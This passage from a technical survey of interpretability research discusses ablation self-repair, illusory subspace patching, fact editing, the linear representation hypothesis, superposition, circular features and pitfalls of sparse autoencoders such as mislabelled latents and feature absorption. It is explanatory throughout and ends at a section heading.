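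Researchers once expected the removal of an important component to do at least as much harm as its own contribution to the output would suggest. Later components would lose an input they relied on, which should only make things worse. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this on a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer they compared two quantities:

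- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held fixed.
- The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was the smaller of the two. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also did so less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, and others call it self-repair.

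An earlier study of GPT-2 suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. It is unclear why a network would develop protection against damage that never occurs in use.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads and on ordinary text. They defined it as:

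> self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied so much from token to token that no fixed percentage would describe it. Sometimes the model did better after the ablation than before.

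Perhaps 30% of this repair comes from something much simpler than a backup head. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale factor S that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, which magnifies everything that remains. For a head with no later layers to respond to it:

> change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

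Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. The size of this effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens when Rushing and Nanda replaced its output with a value from other text, and on all of them when they used zeros. For another head, using zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it.

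A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing in the intact network. The compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still finds many important parts, but it can rank their importance wrongly. Comparing direct and total effects shows that something has compensated, but doesn't settle how to divide credit between a head that normally performs the function and one that takes over in its absence.

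More recent work suggests that later layers counteract earlier ones even without an intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated directions. GPT-2, which much of the early patching research used, did not show this pattern.

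To check that one layer was responding to the other, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution up and down. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, which resembles self-repair. They caution that such a large change creates states that never occur in normal use. A closer analysis showed that the second layer cancels some parts of the first layer's output almost entirely and reinforces others. So finding a feature in one layer's output doesn't show that the rest of the network could use it, because the next layer may have cancelled it.

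### Patching a single direction

If features are directions, replacing a whole head or MLP block is too coarse, because it swaps many features at once. Researchers can instead replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction v, a vector of length one. To patch from input A into input B:

> h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Researchers can use training to find a direction such that patching along it changes the output as desired. The best-known method is distributed alignment search. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that patching along a direction can have this effect even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

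A toy network takes a number x, stores (x, 0, x) in three hidden units, and computes its output with the weights (0, 2, 1). The output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, so the network copies its input through the third unit. The first unit varies with x but is disconnected from the output because its outgoing weight is zero. The second unit is dormant, meaning its value is always zero, although changing that value would change the output.

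Suppose we now run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). They differ by 4 along the first unit, and the patch spreads that difference equally over the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, the same as if the patch had changed the third unit. The patch produced this output by turning a difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, into activity in the second unit, which is never active in normal use. An experimenter who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that the first two units carry x to it.

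Large networks have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP block maps 3,072 neurons back to a stream of width 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues trained directions to carry information about which name comes first in the task with "John" and "Mary". They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

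| What they patched | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8 | 0.0 |
| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

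The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when the part that the block ignores is removed, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. For the stream, the part removed is the one ignored by the three main heads that copy the name to the output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which could not have stored anything about names.

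Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check for a disconnected part also rejects good directions. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third unit, (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. But it splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the second piece alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so even this direction would count as illusory under the check. Wu and colleagues argue that activations will generally vary across inputs in ways that later weights ignore. They see this as a fact about the geometry of representations that interpretability methods should be able to discover.

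Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They think a patch that flips 4.2% of answers has found no relevant structure. The measure of reduced preference can show a large effect when behaviour hardly changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference drops by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually share a task, so three components that each remove half the original preference would together reverse the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may simply return the second prompt's answer.

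The reply shows that the check can't decide the matter alone. But it doesn't explain away the result with random weights or the failure of the whole-MLP patch, which are good reasons to doubt that GPT-2 normally uses the MLP direction. The two groups also agree on where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction in the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers and the one in the MLP about 4%. The residual stream direction was convincing because Makelov and colleagues also found that earlier heads write to it and that it lies close to the direction to which the later name-copying heads are most sensitive.

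Lin and Liu say that any patching study should state its assumptions, including that there are no dormant parallel circuits. They add that even Makelov and colleagues describe the assumptions behind their critique without formally listing them.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If patching finds where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change it. Meng and colleagues followed their localisation experiments with a method called ROME, which edits the output matrix W of one MLP block:

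> W′ = W + a bᵀ

For an activation x, the block's output gains the term (b · x) a. The vector b responds to the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and a pushes the model towards the new answer, such as "Rome". In many studies, researchers have treated successful edits of this kind as confirmation that they had found the right location.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit at the location identified by patching doesn't show that editing works better where the localisation effect is stronger, that the edit has to be made there, or that no other location would be better. When they compared locations, the patching results did not predict where editing would work best. Edits also succeeded in layers where, according to patching, the fact was not stored.

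Makelov and colleagues use the subspace illusion to explain why edits can succeed in unexpected places. They showed that a ROME edit is often close to an intervention along a single direction in the MLP's neurons, and that part of that direction normally has no effect on the block's output. When they removed that part, the intervention almost completely stopped producing the new answer. The edit can therefore create a route from the subject to the answer in a layer that had no role in recalling the original fact. This explanation doesn't establish where the fact was stored, and Zhang and Nanda's results make the original location less certain, since the peak in the middle layers depended so heavily on noise.

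Localisation means finding the components the unedited network uses, while editing requires only a place where a change can produce a new output, and there may be many such places. A successful edit should also change the facts that logically follow from the edited one, but Makelov and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which this often didn't happen.

### What steering adds

Steering raises the same issue, because a vector can push a model towards a behaviour that the model usually produces in another way. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which steering vectors induced refusal. They also cite work in which a probe detected a concept accurately, but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change behaviour.

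The strength of the push also matters. Patrawala and colleagues note that in one well-known study of features in a Claude model, effective steering could require setting a feature to up to ten times its highest value on ordinary text. They suggest that smaller pushes may fail because the next layer cancels them. In their experiments, this cancellation began to weaken once they had more than doubled a layer's contribution. They haven't tested whether this explains the steering results, but they propose steering along directions that the next layer doesn't cancel. If that worked at normal strengths, it would be better evidence about the model's ordinary computation than a push that takes the activation far outside its usual range.

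## Are concepts stored as directions in activation space?

Fitting a linear probe, steering with a vector and patching along a direction all rest on one assumption, that a network stores a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Its weak form says that some concepts are directions. Its strong form says that every concept the network uses is a direction, and that an activation h is their weighted sum:

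> h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

φ₁ is the fixed direction for the first concept, and α₁ is how strongly that concept is present in the current input. If the directions are perpendicular and have length one, the dot product of h and φ₁ is α₁. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that only the map from concepts to activations has to be linear. It can still take many nonlinear steps to work out from the text whether a concept is present.

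Several methods can fail if the strong form is false. Linear probes, and erasure based on them, can miss a concept stored in another form. A steering vector can push the activation through states that match no value of the concept. Patching along one direction changes only part of a concept that takes up two directions. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rebuild an activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. The problem is worst for them because they would break activations into the wrong kind of unit.

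The assumption has spread quickly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers they reviewed cited the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a linear method.

### Evidence from probes and steering

The way networks compute gives good reason to expect them to store concepts as directions. Most of a network's computation is multiplying vectors by matrices, and a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. If an earlier layer has stored a concept as a direction, the neuron can detect it in one step. Most other formats would take several layers to decode.

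Researchers have used probes to find linear codes for many properties, including the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places. OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello, also stores the board linearly, but researchers didn't see this at first because they trained linear probes to classify pieces as black or white. Those probes were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear code. When researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99% in the fourth of seven layers.

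This success also shows why the hypothesis is hard to test. After any failed probe, a defender can say that the researcher picked the wrong concept. Defenders of the weak form, which holds only that some concepts are stored as directions, can always say that the tested concept isn't one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and data for each claim, and to state whether the concept can merely be decoded linearly or whether the model uses the linear code.

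Steering experiments provide evidence on the second claim. When researchers amplified one direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model began bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers. Similar interventions have changed sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) takes these results as good support for the weak form but calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for language models. Its version of the strong form, however, also requires the directions to be universal and cleanly separated.

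Some linear codes seem to depend on the training data. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues, who tried to get from a subject to a related object with one linear map. This worked for relations whose pairs often appear together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, and failed for rarer pairings such as companies and their chief executives. Models had learned both relations well, so learning a fact doesn't guarantee a linear code for it. The existing proofs that training favours linear codes cover only the last layer, but researchers usually find the clearest ones in the middle of the network, and nobody has explained this mismatch.

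### Do the individual axes mean anything?

If concepts are directions, they might line up with single entries of the activation vector or point anywhere. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same. Rotation is the simplest example. Suppose we rotate every vector in the residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it to undo the rotation. The model's outputs stay the same, although every entry of the stream has changed. The stream therefore has a non-privileged basis, and there is no reason to expect a single entry to have a meaning of its own.

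Inside an MLP block the axes do matter, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Because the rotation changes the result, the neurons form a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but does not guarantee that they will. It is also consistent with the compact neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found.

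### Storing more features than there are dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues built a very small network in which they could watch this happen. They made up n features. In each artificial input x, every feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n values into m dimensions and tries to recover them:

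> h = W x
>
> x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, and b is a list of offsets. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

> loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With ReLU, it does the same as long as the features are usually active. As they become rarer, it starts to store more than m. For five features in two dimensions, the network first gives each of the two most important ones its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, in a pentagon.

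When the five features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, the pentagon is regular, so neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two neighbours of length one is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, so switching on one feature interferes with its neighbours by making them look 31% active. The table gives the network's readings with no offset, first when only feature 1 has the value 1, then when features 1 and 3 both do.

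| Feature | Angle | Only 1 active, before ReLU | Only 1 active, after ReLU | 1 and 3 active, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

With one feature active, ReLU removes the large negative interference without adding error, leaving only the two readings of 0.31. Elhage and colleagues found that the network reduces these with a slightly negative offset and lengthens its vectors to compensate for the offset.

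The code can fail when two features are active at once. Features 1 and 3 add up to a vector pointing exactly along feature 2, which then gets the highest reading although it is absent. Sparsity matters because it makes such overlaps rare. Two or more features coincide on about 2% of inputs if each is active 5% of the time, which keeps large errors infrequent enough to tolerate, but on 81% if each is active half the time.

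Two dimensions have room for few nearly perpendicular directions, but the number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of around 0.016. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons even when later layers have to read each feature linearly.

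None of this establishes that real language models use superposition, because the researchers chose the toy network's features and made them sparse. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and they suspect that the neat geometry is partly specific to their model.

If superposition occurs in real models, it also makes their weights harder to interpret. In the pentagon, the weight of 0.31 between features 1 and 2 looks like a real connection, but it exists only because the model has fewer dimensions than features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model.

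Researchers often point to polysemantic neurons as evidence of superposition. When a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, but this can also happen without superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores cats along (1, 1) and cars along (1, −1). The directions are perpendicular and there are as many dimensions as features, so there is no superposition, yet the first neuron responds to both cats and cars. Barez and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods can find readable features without superposition, so the success of those methods doesn't prove superposition either.

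### Circles and onions

Days of the week fit badly on a line, because Sunday and Monday would end up at opposite ends. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split this way, but points on a circle don't, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other.

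Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible multidimensional features by grouping sparse-autoencoder dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, then examining the shape each group formed in the activations. In GPT-2, three groups formed circles, with the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each in order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the day, month and year circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a combined score for irreducibility. The researchers couldn't explain why they had found so few other interpretable examples.

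They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 despite having the circles. For the two capable models, the researchers trained a probe to place day number d at the point

> (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7)

The researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. When they tried other points in the plane of one Mistral layer, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle's center.

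This is strong evidence against the idea that each concept has a single direction, but weaker evidence against the idea that an activation is a sum of parts for different concepts. A circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, so an activation could still be a sum of contributions from many small subspaces, some with one dimension and some with more. Engels and colleagues propose this and revise the superposition hypothesis accordingly.

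Small recurrent networks provide a more radical counterexample. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs, which read one token at a time, to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest ones stored the token at each position at a different magnitude, roughly as the digits in 352 stand for hundreds, tens and ones. Csordás and colleagues compare the result to an onion, with a layer for each position. Any direction cuts through several layers, so no set of separate linear subspaces can isolate the tokens.

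That refutes the strong form as a claim about all neural networks, but it is weak evidence about large language models. Networks with 48 or 64 hidden units learned only the onion solution. Those with 128 or more learned to give each position its own linear subspace, although their codes were also compatible with an onion mechanism.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle of the circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight steering with steering along the curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve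 through the averages. A smooth curve like this is a manifold, as is a smooth surface in more dimensions.

Following the curve moved the model's answer through the days in order. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The researchers also measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model gives without intervention:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
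|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line, though the resemblance was only loose when the concept was age.

The curve passes through seven averages, one for each day, and the fitting procedure determines the points between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether those in-between points play any role in the model's computation. When they steered at layer 2 of the same model, the output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly between days. The smooth transitions appeared only when they steered at layer 28, where little computation remains before the output.

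In a test by Gupta and colleagues, time of day behaved like an ordinary direction, not like a position between two days on the circle of weekdays. Engels and colleagues had earlier seen "very early on Monday" shift towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but with explicit clock times they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. When the model completed "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by about a minute. An equally large push along an early–late direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

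Activations for sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps either. They mostly moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the circle. The case for seven separate states is fairly strong, but it partly relies on the idea that a network is less sensitive to small changes around states it is normally in, which researchers haven't fully established. Days are also discrete to begin with, so continuous concepts such as colour or age might behave differently.

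The shape of a representation may also reveal little about the algorithm the model uses. Several groups, including Tiblias and colleagues (2026), have recovered real-world relations between places and times from activations, so the geometry often does reflect meaning. But Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Feucht and colleagues (2026) as showing that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to compute. According to that study's title, Llama reasons about such concepts with base-10 addition. This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, which showed that the plane carries the identity of the day, but not that the model adds two days by rotating.

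### What "feature" has meant

The number of features in the weekday circle depends on how "feature" is defined, and the word has had at least four technical uses.

| A feature is a … | This takes for granted that … |
|---|---|
| Neuron | the basis is privileged and each neuron stands for one concept |
| Direction | one dimension is enough and the direction means the same on every input |
| Dictionary entry | activations are sums of a few entries, and the learned dictionary matches the network's own units |
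| Circuit node | the unit affects later computation, and its effects can be separated from those of other units |

Researchers who look for features in individual neurons may find none for weekdays. It takes at least two directions to span the plane that contains the circle of weekdays, and a sparse autoencoder tends to use many dictionary entries to represent it. In a circuit diagram, the whole circle could be a single node.

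Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, which seemed too broad, or as a property that people can understand, which would exclude properties that a network represents but we don't yet understand. They leaned towards defining it as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace a feature, even a randomly chosen plane, and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues require the structure to predict a concept and also affect the behaviour associated with it, which a random plane almost certainly wouldn't do. They also mention a more sceptical view, that some features emerge from the dynamics of circuits rather than being stored objects.

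The choice of what counts as one feature affects whether superposition can be tested. Showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions requires counting the features, and counting dictionary entries would turn the week into many concepts instead of one.

### What survives if only the weak form holds

Current evidence supports only the weak form of the hypothesis, but many results don't depend on the strong form. A result stands if the researchers tested the particular direction they make claims about. The OthelloGPT probes still decode the board, and intervening on the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues found still changes which name GPT-2 rates as more likely. Superposition doesn't require the strong form either, since small subspaces can be packed together just as directions can.

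Theorems that assume the hypothesis are affected more, because they no longer apply to any model, layer or concept for which it fails. Lee and colleagues argue that observations from experiments that merely assumed it still stand, but that the experimental method is less justified if nobody tried a nonlinear alternative. Negative conclusions are most at risk, such as the claim that a layer lacks some information because a linear probe couldn't find it.

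Researchers also cannot assume that a result about one concept applies to another, even when the two share a name. One study of "gender" examined the difference between "king" and "queen", while another examined the stereotypes in a sentence about a nurse. Showing that a model stores the first as a direction gives no evidence about how it stores the second.

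## Do sparse autoencoders find the units the network uses?

Probes and steering vectors require a researcher to choose a concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of directions by reconstructing millions of activations from one place in a language model, using a few dictionary entries for each activation. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. If a model stores concepts as directions in superposition, the dictionary entries might be those directions.

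### From activation to dictionary and back

The encoder turns an activation h into a list z, with one number for each dictionary entry, or latent. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation of h:

> z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
>
> ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc works like a linear probe for one latent, and ReLU sets negative readings to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. In all of them, only about 35 to 44 latents were active on an average token.

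With so many latents, an SAE could rebuild activations in countless meaningless ways. Training therefore adds a penalty for activity:

> loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The penalty works only if every decoder column has a fixed length, normally one. Otherwise training could double each column and halve each zᵢ, which leaves ĥ unchanged and halves the penalty. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero without reducing the number of active latents.

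The penalty also makes active latents too weak. If a latent's correct value is a, training chooses the value z that minimises (a − z)² + λz, which is z = a − λ/2. Newer variants avoid this by controlling how many latents are active instead of how large their values are. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch during training, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged. All three still favour reconstructions that use few latents.

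In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer and found latents that seemed much easier to interpret than neurons. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million latents. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in both text and images. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts one of the steering experiments, in which setting a "transit infrastructure" latent to five times its usual maximum changed the model's advice on reaching a nearby grocery store from "walk" to "walk across the bridge".

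### How latents get their labels

Nobody can inspect millions of latents by hand, so researchers automate the labelling. They collect the passages on which a latent is most active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. To score the description, a model uses it to predict the latent's value on each token of new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Bills and colleagues introduced this method, called simulation scoring, in 2023. It takes a lot of compute, so many studies use less demanding tests. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe these tests in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In detection scoring, the model identifies which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent.

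A wrong label can get a high score. Suppose a latent has the values 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6 on the tokens "her", "dark", "coffee", "and" and "coffin". Given the label "coffee", the scoring model predicts 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0, and the correlation is 0.75. If the sample does not include "coffin", the correlation is 1.

Ronge and colleagues found such a latent in Llama 3.1 8B. It was labelled "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". When they turned it down, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent affects the output, but it seems to represent the letters "coff" rather than the drink. A latent labelled as being about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled as discussions of climate change was active on almost 97% of tokens.

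Ronge and colleagues tested five latents in a single layer that had labels about coffee. They wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label, but the matching latent was the most active one for only two of the five lists. Other labels fitted well, including one for expressions of sadness and one for hypothetical phrases such as "would have". The researchers chose their examples by hand, so the study gives no error rate. A bad label also doesn't prove that the latent is a bad unit, because language models process text as word fragments, and a direction that means "coff" may well be useful for processing them.

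### Four assumptions about the dictionary

To explain a model's behaviour by its latents, researchers need more than accurate labels. Lin and Liu list four assumptions behind such explanations:

1. The dictionary recovers the network's own basis, meaning the directions the network itself uses, and not an arbitrary alternative.
2. Latents are atomic, so they do not split into simpler ones.
3. Each latent has a single meaning.
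4. The dictionary is complete, so no feature that affects the model's behaviour is missing.

According to Lin and Liu, neither Bricken and colleagues nor Templeton and colleagues stated these assumptions formally. Templeton and colleagues did say that they thought their largest dictionary was orders of magnitude too small to be complete.

### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. To sort many latents at once, they classed a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller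 SAE.

In a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768. One of these responded to "make sure". Where it was active, the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher than elsewhere, while the smaller SAE's was 0.59 higher. The smaller SAE was bound to miss a lot because it had no more latents than the residual stream has dimensions. But each doubling up to 12,288 still added latents with no close match in the smaller SAE, and the average error was still falling at 98,304, so none of the sizes tested was complete.

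Larger dictionaries split a smaller dictionary's latents into several. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also merge latents, so increasing dictionary size does more than add detail. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. An SAE with room for nine can learn one latent for each combination and use only one for a blue square. This lowers the sparsity penalty, although the model still represents colour and shape separately.

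Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It rebuilt 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four dictionary entries for each. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

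These results count against atomicity, but they don't show which level the model uses. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what distinguishes the latents lies outside the parts it found. Later layers might also respond to the Einstein direction as a whole, even though it overlaps with the direction for scientists. Researchers would need to intervene on the model to decide between these possibilities, because both SAEs learn only to reconstruct vectors.

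### Latents with holes in them

A latent can have a sensible label and still fail to activate on some inputs that fit it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied latents that seem to detect a word's first letter. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Another latent, 1085, responded to "short" in its various spellings, and its decoder direction included a small "starts with S" component. This component was only about a fifth as large as the one in latent 6510's decoder direction, but latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

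The researchers then asked the model for the first letter of "short". Ablating latent 1085 affected the answer far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085 before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The more specific latent had taken over part of the general latent's function, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

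The sparsity penalty causes this. Let s and t be perpendicular directions of length one for "starts with S" and "short". The token "short" always has both features, so its activation is s + t, while "sun" has only s. Two dictionaries can rebuild both tokens exactly:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | s and t | s and (s + t)/√2 |
| Latent values on "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
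| Latent values on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Sum of values on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

The absorbing dictionary has the lower penalty. It also uses one active latent for "short" instead of two, so limiting the number of active latents favours it too. The encoder can produce these values with the rows s − t and √2 t, because (s − t) · (s + t) = 0.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. Their SAE recovered all four when the features occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. They proved that absorption lowers the loss in that setting. They also found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and none of these matched an ordinary linear probe at detecting first letters. This is a serious defect for someone monitoring a model, because a latent that seems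 to track deception might fail to activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own latent.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

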